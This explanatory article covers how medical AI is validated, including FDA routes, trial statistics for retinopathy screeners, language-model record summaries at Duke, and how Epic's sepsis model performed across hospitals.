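# Validating narrow clinical models and general-purpose language models in medicine

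## What are the two kinds of model, and what is validation?

Doctors and hospitals use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence. A narrow clinical model produces one defined output, such as a risk score or a finding on a scan, from a fixed kind of input. A general-purpose language model is trained on a very large body of text and writes answers to requests in ordinary language on any subject. Validation means gathering evidence that a model does what people rely on it to do, for the patients they use it on.

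Medical regulators gained their experience of validation with narrow models. Since 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). As of June 2026, none appeared to be a generative-AI-enabled device, the FDA's term for a device whose output or function depends on a model that creates new content.

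### One fixed task, or any request at all

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught in time. AEYE-DS, made by AEYE Health, screens for it. A clinic worker with no background in eye imaging takes one photograph of each eye, and the software returns "more than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or a request for a better picture. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of it in more than 1,200 patients. The makers had settled the input, the possible answers and the group of patients before the first patient was screened. Many narrow models are also "locked", which in the FDA's glossary means that the same input always yields the same output and that the model does not change with use.

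A doctor might open the record of a patient on the ward and ask a language model to summarise the admission, suggest what could explain the falling kidney function, and draft a letter to the family doctor. The same model answers all three requests. The first requires condensing the record, the second requires inference, and the third requires a text that someone who has never seen the record can act on. The model might do one of these tasks well and another badly, and nobody listed the requests in advance.

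Duke University's health system has a language-model tool, Scout, for searching and summarising patient records, and its logs show how wide that list becomes. Over 11 months, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks using 46,485 distinct prompts, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Summaries made up 40% of the tasks. The rest divided fairly evenly between looking up facts, drafting text, evaluating or deriving something from the record, and pulling details into structured fields. The tasks were this varied even though Duke deliberately restricts Scout to one patient's record at a time and states that it does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Like many hospitals and software firms, Duke built its tool on a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that a third party supplies.

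### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is a collection of entries that many people have made for different purposes. Some entries are coded, such as diagnosis codes, medication orders and laboratory values. Most of the words are in free-text notes, which doctors, nurses and therapists write at each visit or on each day of a hospital stay. The record also includes reports on scans and tissue samples, and the problem list, a running list of the patient's active conditions.

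Much of the text in medical records is repeated from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes on almost two million patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. They marked as duplicate any run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The share grew from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Clinicians have a sensible reason to copy, because the software requires a new document for each encounter and pasting a fact forward is the main way to keep it in view. But copying also spreads errors, until there are too many copies for anyone to correct.

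Only some of the coded entries are as reliable as they look. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* reports that one Florida health system's records and the bills sent to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed on high blood pressure for about 99% of patients but on heart attack for only about 50%. A heart attack treated elsewhere may leave a bill but no local code, which could explain part of the gap. Problem lists are also often incomplete. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) cites consistent findings that 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions are missing from them, and its own review of 103 studies found continuing disagreement about what counts as a "problem". In the survey reported in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), one in five patients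 who had read a visit note reported an error in it, and 40% of those thought the error was serious, although only about a fifth of the people invited replied.

This makes "correct" hard to define for text that a model writes from a record. If the medication list still shows a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking last year, a summary that repeats the entry matches the record but is wrong about the patient. Omissions are also hard to judge, because a surgeon and a social worker need different facts from the same admission.

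Some entries also mean less than their words suggest. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who writes that a cancer is "unlikely" to return. The doctor may not suspect a recurrence at all, and may mention it only because the patient keeps asking. A model can interpret the same phrase to mean that the doctor is actively considering the possibility.

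Their experiment tested what happens when such a phrase enters the record. They added tentative diagnoses that were not in the records to notes from 300 hospital admissions, then had language models summarise each stay. The main model they tested carried the planted diagnosis into its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Standard scores of summary quality did not detectably change. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged only 14 to be unsupported, so it is debatable which of them were errors.

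### The claim and the yardstick

Validating a model requires a claim to test. In device regulation, that claim is the intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers the product. It determines whether the product is a medical device and what the maker must prove. The US rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, bases intended use on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent.

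A narrow model can have a very specific intended use. IDx-DR, another retinopathy screener, won FDA authorisation in 2018 for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and for one model of camera. The FDA summary reprinted on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma, another eye disease for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk. A "not detected" result therefore counts as correct for a patient who has glaucoma but healthy retinal vessels. This is a fair way to score the software, provided the clinic knows the limit. A language model is easy to use for purposes its maker has not claimed. For example, a doctor can ask a tool offered for summarising records to make a diagnosis.

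Testers score a model's output against a reference standard, the accepted correct answer. The FDA's glossary defines it as the best available method of establishing the true state of affairs, so it can still be wrong. In the AEYE-DS trials, professional photographers photographed the retina through dilated pupils, taking wider and more detailed pictures than the software received, and added a cross-sectional scan. Three certified readers at an independent centre graded these images without seeing the software's answer, and the majority grade served as the reference standard.

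A standard like this is harder to find for the doctor's three requests. The second can be checked against the eventual diagnosis, if there is one. For summaries, Liu and colleagues used a clinician's written account of the hospital stay, and part of their scoring measured how closely the model's wording matched it, which rewards resemblance to one doctor's prose. A letter has no single right version, so experts have to judge it, and the result depends heavily on who they are. Yeh and colleagues report that in April 2026, clinicians at Duke evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task before any faulty output reached a patient's chart.

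### Measuring accuracy

The arithmetic is simple when the answer is yes or no. In a hypothetical example, a narrow model checks 1,000 people with diabetes for eye disease, which 100 of them have according to the reference standard.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags disease | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 180 |
| Model finds no disease | 10 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 820 |
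| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 810 / 900 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 180 = 50%.
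- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of it: TN / (TN + FN) = 810 / 820 = 98.8%.

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is thus wrong about half the people it flags, because healthy people outnumber sick ones nine to one. If only 20 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same model would give 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 16%. The first AEYE-DS study showed the same effect. In that study, 12.3% of participants had the disease, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 91%, yet the positive predictive value was 60%. The negative predictive value was 98.9%. These results may be acceptable for a screening test, since a false alarm usually leads to a visit to an eye specialist, but they would not be if a flag led directly to surgery.

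Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5. In the invented group there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.85 means the model ranks 76,500 of them correctly.

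A model can rank people correctly and still give them the wrong risks. Halving every patient's predicted risk, for example, leaves the AUC unchanged because the order stays the same. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If the model gives 200 of the 1,000 people a risk of 10%, about 20 of those 200 should turn out to have the disease.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a real model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model had an AUC of 0.81 on 38,642 patients whose data were not used to build it. Its predictions matched observed outcomes well up to a risk of about 15%, but above 20% it overestimated the risk. A doctor who used the model to reserve a drastic treatment for high-risk patients would therefore be relying on it in the range where it overestimates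 risk.

None of these formulas applies directly to a two-page summary, which offers no single yes, no or probability to count.

### Three stages of checking, and who does them

Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" for the step in which developers compare candidate models and adjust their settings, but in medicine the checking that matters starts once the model is finished. The FDA calls the earlier step "tuning" because US device regulations give "validation" a different meaning. The FDA also says in its glossary, an educational text with no legal force, that test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning.

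In premarket review, a regulator judges whether the evidence supports the maker's claim well enough for the product to go on sale. In the European Union, this is often done by a notified body, an organisation that a government designates to assess devices. The maker normally produces the evidence. For example, AEYE Health's staff helped to write up the AEYE-DS trials, while the outside reading centre supplied the reference standard. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the US system, regulators judge a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged.

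External validation tests whether the finished model works on patients or at sites that weren't used to develop it. The tester applies the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting it to the new data. Riley and colleagues distinguish a test in a similar population, which shows whether the original result can be reproduced, from a test in a deliberately different setting, which shows whether the model also works there. They expect some miscalibration in either case, and more when the new patients differ more from the original ones. A premarket trial can also serve as external validation if its sites supplied none of the development data. Ideally, though, independent researchers carry out the validation, according to *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of the published advice.

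Post-market surveillance checks whether the product still works in daily use and whether it has harmed anyone. Performance can drift as patients, diseases or data collection methods change, even if the software stays the same. Device makers must report adverse events to the regulator, but the cases occur in the hospital, which may be the only party able to compare the product's output with what later happened to the patient.

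Hospitals also check tools themselves before letting staff rely on them. Duke's scheme for Scout, which covers prompts that users save for reuse, is unusually explicit. A clinician who saves a prompt for personal use must check every answer. To share it with up to about five people, a team must show more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patient cases. To share it with up to about 20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Release across the health system requires formal approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, users had saved and run 752 prompts, two of which had completed this last step. Saved prompts accounted for 19% of Scout's use. The scheme did not cover the other 81% of requests, so the person who typed each request was left to check the answer.

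## What must a narrow model show before it is sold?

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. How much evidence the FDA requires depends on what the maker claims for the device, how much harm it could do, and whether a similar device is already on sale.

### From the claim to the route

The maker first states the device's intended use, which is its general purpose. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) distinguishes this from the "indications for use", which name the conditions, patients and settings the device is for. The FDA reviews the evidence against both.

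The next step is to determine the device's risk class. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, can do little harm. Class II covers moderate risk and includes many AI devices. Class III is for devices that sustain life or pose significant risk. The same algorithm could have to meet quite different requirements depending on its claimed use. Software that measures a lung nodule for a radiologist to review is less risky than software that tells a patient no follow-up is necessary.

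Most makers then use 510(k) clearance, named after a section of US device law. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests or tests on stored patient images are often enough, without a clinical trial.

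A novel device has no predicate, but if its risk is low to moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type and sets "special controls", conditions that every later device of that type must meet. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires robust clinical evidence.

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. The software company IntuitionLabs quotes the FDA's warning that the list is "not a comprehensive resource".

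### What the evidence has to establish

In December 2017, the FDA published guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which was in place for eight years. It adopted principles that regulators from several countries had agreed on, and divided the evidence into three parts.

Valid clinical association means that the software's output corresponds to a real medical condition. This is easy to show for retinopathy, since doctors have long recognised small bulges and bleeding in the retina's blood vessels as signs of the disease. Analytical validation means that the software processes its input correctly and gives accurate, repeatable output. For example, Innolitics' *K221183* records that the maker's precision study of AEYE-DS, the retinopathy screener from the previous section, found consistent results across operators and devices. Clinical validation means that the output achieves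 the claimed purpose in the intended patients and setting.

A product can pass one part and fail another. Software that measured the colour of the iris perfectly would pass analytical validation, but it would have no valid clinical association if its maker sold it as a test for liver disease.

The FDA withdrew this guidance on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The law firm sees the withdrawal as part of a wider deregulatory push, and *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) also links it to the recent relaxation of digital health rules. FDA guidance does not bind makers, so the legal duty to show safety and effectiveness is unchanged. But makers, and outsiders judging their evidence, have lost the agency's own description of what complete evidence includes.

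### Accuracy tests and reader studies

The basic test of a narrow model measures its standalone accuracy. The maker locks the software, including its cut-off, runs it on cases it has never processed, and compares its answers with a reference standard. If the cut-off weren't locked, developers could look at the results and then pick whichever value happened to suit those patients.

Testers can use retrospective cases, which come from an archive, or prospective cases, for which they recruit patients and then collect the data. Archives are cheaper and quicker to use, but they may leave out the blurred photographs and failed attempts that clinic staff have to deal with.

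A rigorous test also has an acceptance threshold that the maker sets in advance. The lower end of the model's 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, must exceed that threshold, because a small sample can produce a high raw percentage by luck. If a model detects disease in 90 of 100 diseased patients, the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, so the model meets a threshold of 80% but not one of 85%.

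Many products only advise clinicians, so even an accurate one can fail to help if, for example, radiologists ignore its correct warnings or accept its false ones. A reader study tests how clinicians perform with the tool by having them interpret the same cases with and without it. In a typical design, a dozen radiologists might read 200 scans, half of them with the tool, and wait several weeks so that they forget the cases. They then read all the scans again with the conditions swapped. The analysis has to account for differences in the readers' skill and the scans' difficulty, or the result may apply only to those twelve radiologists.

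A weakness of reader studies is that participants may pay more attention to the software's mistakes than they would on a busy shift. They know they are in a study, the cases usually include far more disease than they would see on a normal working day, and no patient depends on their answers.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* that only 27% of FDA summaries for AI devices described testing the device together with its human users. The share describing reader studies is lower still, because the 27% includes checks on whether different operators get consistent measurements.

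### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR needed no reader study because no clinician interprets the image. Its validation had to show that the software was accurate without a clinician's help. Its output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main study behind the system's authorisation. Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, operated the system after four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software prompted them to try again if the quality was poor. After three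 failed attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again.

The reference standard resembled the one for AEYE-DS, with three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin grading wider, three-dimensional pictures.

IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. To keep the company away from the results, an outside contractor locked the software before the study began and held the images and outputs until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results partway through.

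To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The investigators also set higher targets, which they had discussed with the FDA.

| | Level to rule out | Target | Correct answers | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

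The estimates differ slightly from the raw percentages because they come from a statistical model the investigators specified beforehand. The results met both requirements. The plausible range for specificity also stays at or above its higher target, but the range for sensitivity doesn't. The best estimate of sensitivity is above 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be 82%.

The software missed 25 people with disease, though it caught all 16 who had the most advanced form, in which abnormal new vessels grow. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop because the experts in the laboratory had graded the same pictures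 that the software received, whereas the trial's reference standard covered more than twice as much of the retina and used better photographs.

The table leaves out 73 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no complete reference grade. If the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with the lower end of its interval still above 75%. The software could not get adequate pictures of the other 33, and ten of these had the disease. Counting those ten as missed cases would reduce the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%, although a clinic that receives no answer knows that the patient still needs a check.

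The FDA received the De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April, placing the device in class II, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* notes that the decision also created a predicate for later products. AEYE-DS received 510(k) clearance in the same product category in November 2022. Its maker still ran prospective trials, so 510(k) clearance doesn't by itself mean the evidence was thin.

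### How many patients are enough?

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, and in screening they are a minority. Suppose a maker expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) / 0.05² = 138.3

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate that gives 95% confidence. Rounding up, the maker needs 139 diseased patients. If 7% of the people screened have the disease, it must recruit about 1,990 people (139 / 0.07). Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple that number to roughly 7,900. A maker that wants equally precise results for men and women separately needs 139 diseased patients of each sex.

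The IDx-DR investigators had a slightly different aim. They wanted a good chance of ruling out 75% if the true sensitivity was 85%. The standard formula for that comparison is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 149

Here 1.04 corresponds to an 85% chance of success. The plan did require 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. The second number is larger mainly because the specificity to rule out was only 5 percentage points below the target, and a smaller gap takes more people to detect.

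Partway through the trial, the investigators began looking for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that they would find enough people with the disease. This practice is called enrichment. Of the 319 people analysed from this group, 101 (32%) had the disease, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. Enrichment saves time but changes the mix of patients. The investigators corrected the specificity estimate for this but had not planned to correct the sensitivity estimate. If the additional patients had more severe disease that was easier to see, the sensitivity figure could be somewhat too high.

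A high sensitivity is still uncertain if it was measured in only a few diseased patients. AEYE-DS correctly identified 53 of 57 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 93%, and Innolitics gives the confidence interval as 83.3% to 97.2%. This uncertainty is much easier to reduce when testing on archived cases, because the maker can select as many diseased cases as it needs.

### Changing the software afterwards

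All this evidence applies to the version that the maker tested. When IDx updated its software, the FDA reviewed the new version separately, this time through the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the new version gave an answer for 95.18% of final submissions, compared with 96.35% for version 2.0, and that the FDA accepted the two as equivalent. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired a newer system with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial that the company ran for this combination at eight primary care practices in 2023.

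Repeating the review for every update would discourage makers from improving their models. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the original device. Sandalow and colleagues describe its three parts. The description of modifications lists what will change and how often. The modification protocol describes how the maker will retrain the software, test each change, and inform users. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks, and how the maker will handle problems.

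For example, the maker of a retinopathy screener might plan to retrain it for a second camera model. The protocol could require photographs from 300 patients with retinopathy at five new clinics, and a lower confidence limit for sensitivity above 80%. It could also require retesting on the original camera, in case retraining made the software worse on it. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another FDA review.

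This works because the task stays the same, so the maker knows what the updated software should produce and can write the test before making the change. The plan cannot add a new intended use, and it doesn't help with changes nobody anticipated. A company that builds its product on another firm's foundation model may not know what the supplier will change next, so it may have nothing specific to put in the plan.

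### How much evidence do authorised devices have?

The IDx-DR trial is far from typical. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public record for 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. They found clinical performance studies for 505 devices and explicit statements that no such study had been done for 218. For the other 180, it was unclear. Only 145 of the 505 studies included information on results by sex, and 117 by age group.

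Li and colleagues found a similar overall figure in a larger set. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract information from 1,227 FDA summaries up to July 2025, and 54% mentioned clinical testing. The exact percentage is uncertain because the model's answers on that item matched those of human annotators only about 81% of the time. The share of summaries with testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective testing stayed at around 10%.

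Estimates of prospective evidence vary because researchers count different things. Windecker and colleagues identified 41 non-randomised prospective studies and 12 randomised trials, together about 6% of all devices. The record didn't give the design of another 259 studies, some of which may also have been prospective. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. They searched the FDA's summary pages for registration numbers, which misses any trial the maker didn't list there.

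The "3" in their title counts only devices with trials whose main result was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. Trials of diagnostic accuracy don't qualify, so the IDx-DR trial wouldn't count. For retinopathy that seems too strict, since good evidence already shows that finding the disease early and treating it protects sight. That evidence also supports using an accurate screening test, as long as patients with positive results get treatment. The lack of outcome trials is more serious for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital, where it may be unclear what staff should do with a warning or whether acting on it helps.

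The main defence of the system is that it requires evidence in proportion to risk. A program that removes noise from a scan or outlines an organ may need only technical tests, particularly if a radiologist would spot its errors at once. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes an FDA statement that listed devices met the agency's "applicable premarket requirements", including a check that the diversity of study participants suited the intended use. Heavier demands would also have drawbacks. Sandalow and colleagues report that some makers have abandoned promising tools because of the expense and complexity of authorisation.

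A lack of public evidence is also only a weak sign that no evidence exists. The summaries that Li and colleagues studied averaged 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published results doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA's oversight was poor. But without those results, a hospital choosing between two products often can't check the evidence itself.

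The argument from equivalence is harder to defend when a new device differs substantially from its predicate. Of the summaries Li and colleagues analysed, 66% mentioned major changes to the algorithm or software features, and 30% mentioned changes in areas such as clinical use or patient population. These figures are rough because the language model matched human annotators only 76% and 70% of the time on those items. Equivalence also provides little assurance if the evidence for the predicate was weak, and a product can be several steps removed from the last device that anyone tested in patients. Windecker and colleagues note that even a voluntarily recalled device can serve as a predicate.

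Li and colleagues also examined whether premarket evidence was linked to later reports of malfunction or injury. At any given time after authorisation, devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing were 57% less likely to have their first such report. Devices whose main predicate had such a report were about nine times as likely to have one themselves. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it cannot show that testing prevented harm. Widely used types of device generate more reports because more people use them, and companies that pay for clinical studies may also build better products.

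## Do narrow models hold up at new hospitals?

A narrow model can do well in its maker's tests but badly on patients at other hospitals. One of the most closely studied examples is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses, so hospitals want software that warns them before the condition is obvious.

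The Epic Sepsis Model comes with Epic Systems' health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. The first version, released in 2018, is a formula that weights entries in a patient's record and adds them up to give a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. The researchers who later tested it at the University of Michigan thought that easy installation and loose federal regulation had helped it spread.

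### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means that when a patient with sepsis was paired with one without it, the patient with sepsis had the higher score only 63% of the time. Epic's own documents and earlier studies with its customers had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

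Michigan Medicine counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm. At that cut-off, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. Per 1,000 hospital stays, with rounding, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 181 alarms (12%) were correct, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The negative predictive value was 95%, but software that never raised an alarm would have scored 93%, because 93% of stays were free of sepsis.

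The model added even less to what doctors already knew. It flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them received timely antibiotics without its help, either before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. An alarm might have helped the other 183, who account for about five in every 1,000 stays. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of them still got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who had neither an alert nor timely treatment.

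### Epic's objection

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. According to the company's statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, a low cut-off suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one suits ward doctors and nurses. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

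Michigan Medicine's operations committee had picked the cut-off score of 6, which lay within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Hospitals do need to choose a cut-off that suits their staff, but a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of cut-off also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers all possible cut-offs.

The more important disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic counted hospital stays billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combine diagnosis codes or signs of infection with measured evidence of organ failure. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less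 accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that a model developed this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan definition is the fairer test of a tool meant to warn clinicians early.

Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A hospital could benefit from a mediocre model if the alarms made staff more alert to sepsis in general. To show that the model caused such a benefit, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors did not receive the alarms.

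### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first. They set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

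| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The original version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site. Still, at least 74% of alarms were false at every site. The cut-offs also differ so much that a hospital could not safely copy one from another. At Emory's setting of 37, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

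The results also depend on whether researchers evaluate each hospital stay or each score. Most studies take the highest score a patient reaches before sepsis begins and treat the whole stay as one prediction. A nurse, however, has to decide how to respond to the current score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. The new version's AUC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by score, and its positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

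### Different patients

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. The most familiar kind is a difference in patients. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined the original Epic model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. A fast pulse and abnormal blood results stand out in a healthy 30-year-old, but many patients on a cancer ward have them without having sepsis.

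Performance also varies within a single health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They used a shadow deployment, in which the model scored live patients but staff did not see the results. The AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

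*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that at another hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables tested had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Differences in the number of patients could explain some of that gap, because weak links are harder to detect in small groups.

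These differences can outweigh the drop in positive predictive value that usually comes with a rarer disease. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet the positive predictive value was higher. At the cut-off that caught 60% of cases, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and about 17% at Michigan.

### Different labels

A label is the answer attached to each past case, used to train or test the model. Most experts would agree on the label for a broken bone, but sepsis has several competing definitions, each with a different purpose.

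Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions for 198,494 encounters against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The definition behind US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise 0.94 while a critic accurately cited 0.85. Differences in definition could explain some of the gap between Epic's original figures and Michigan's, although the two groups also tested different patients.

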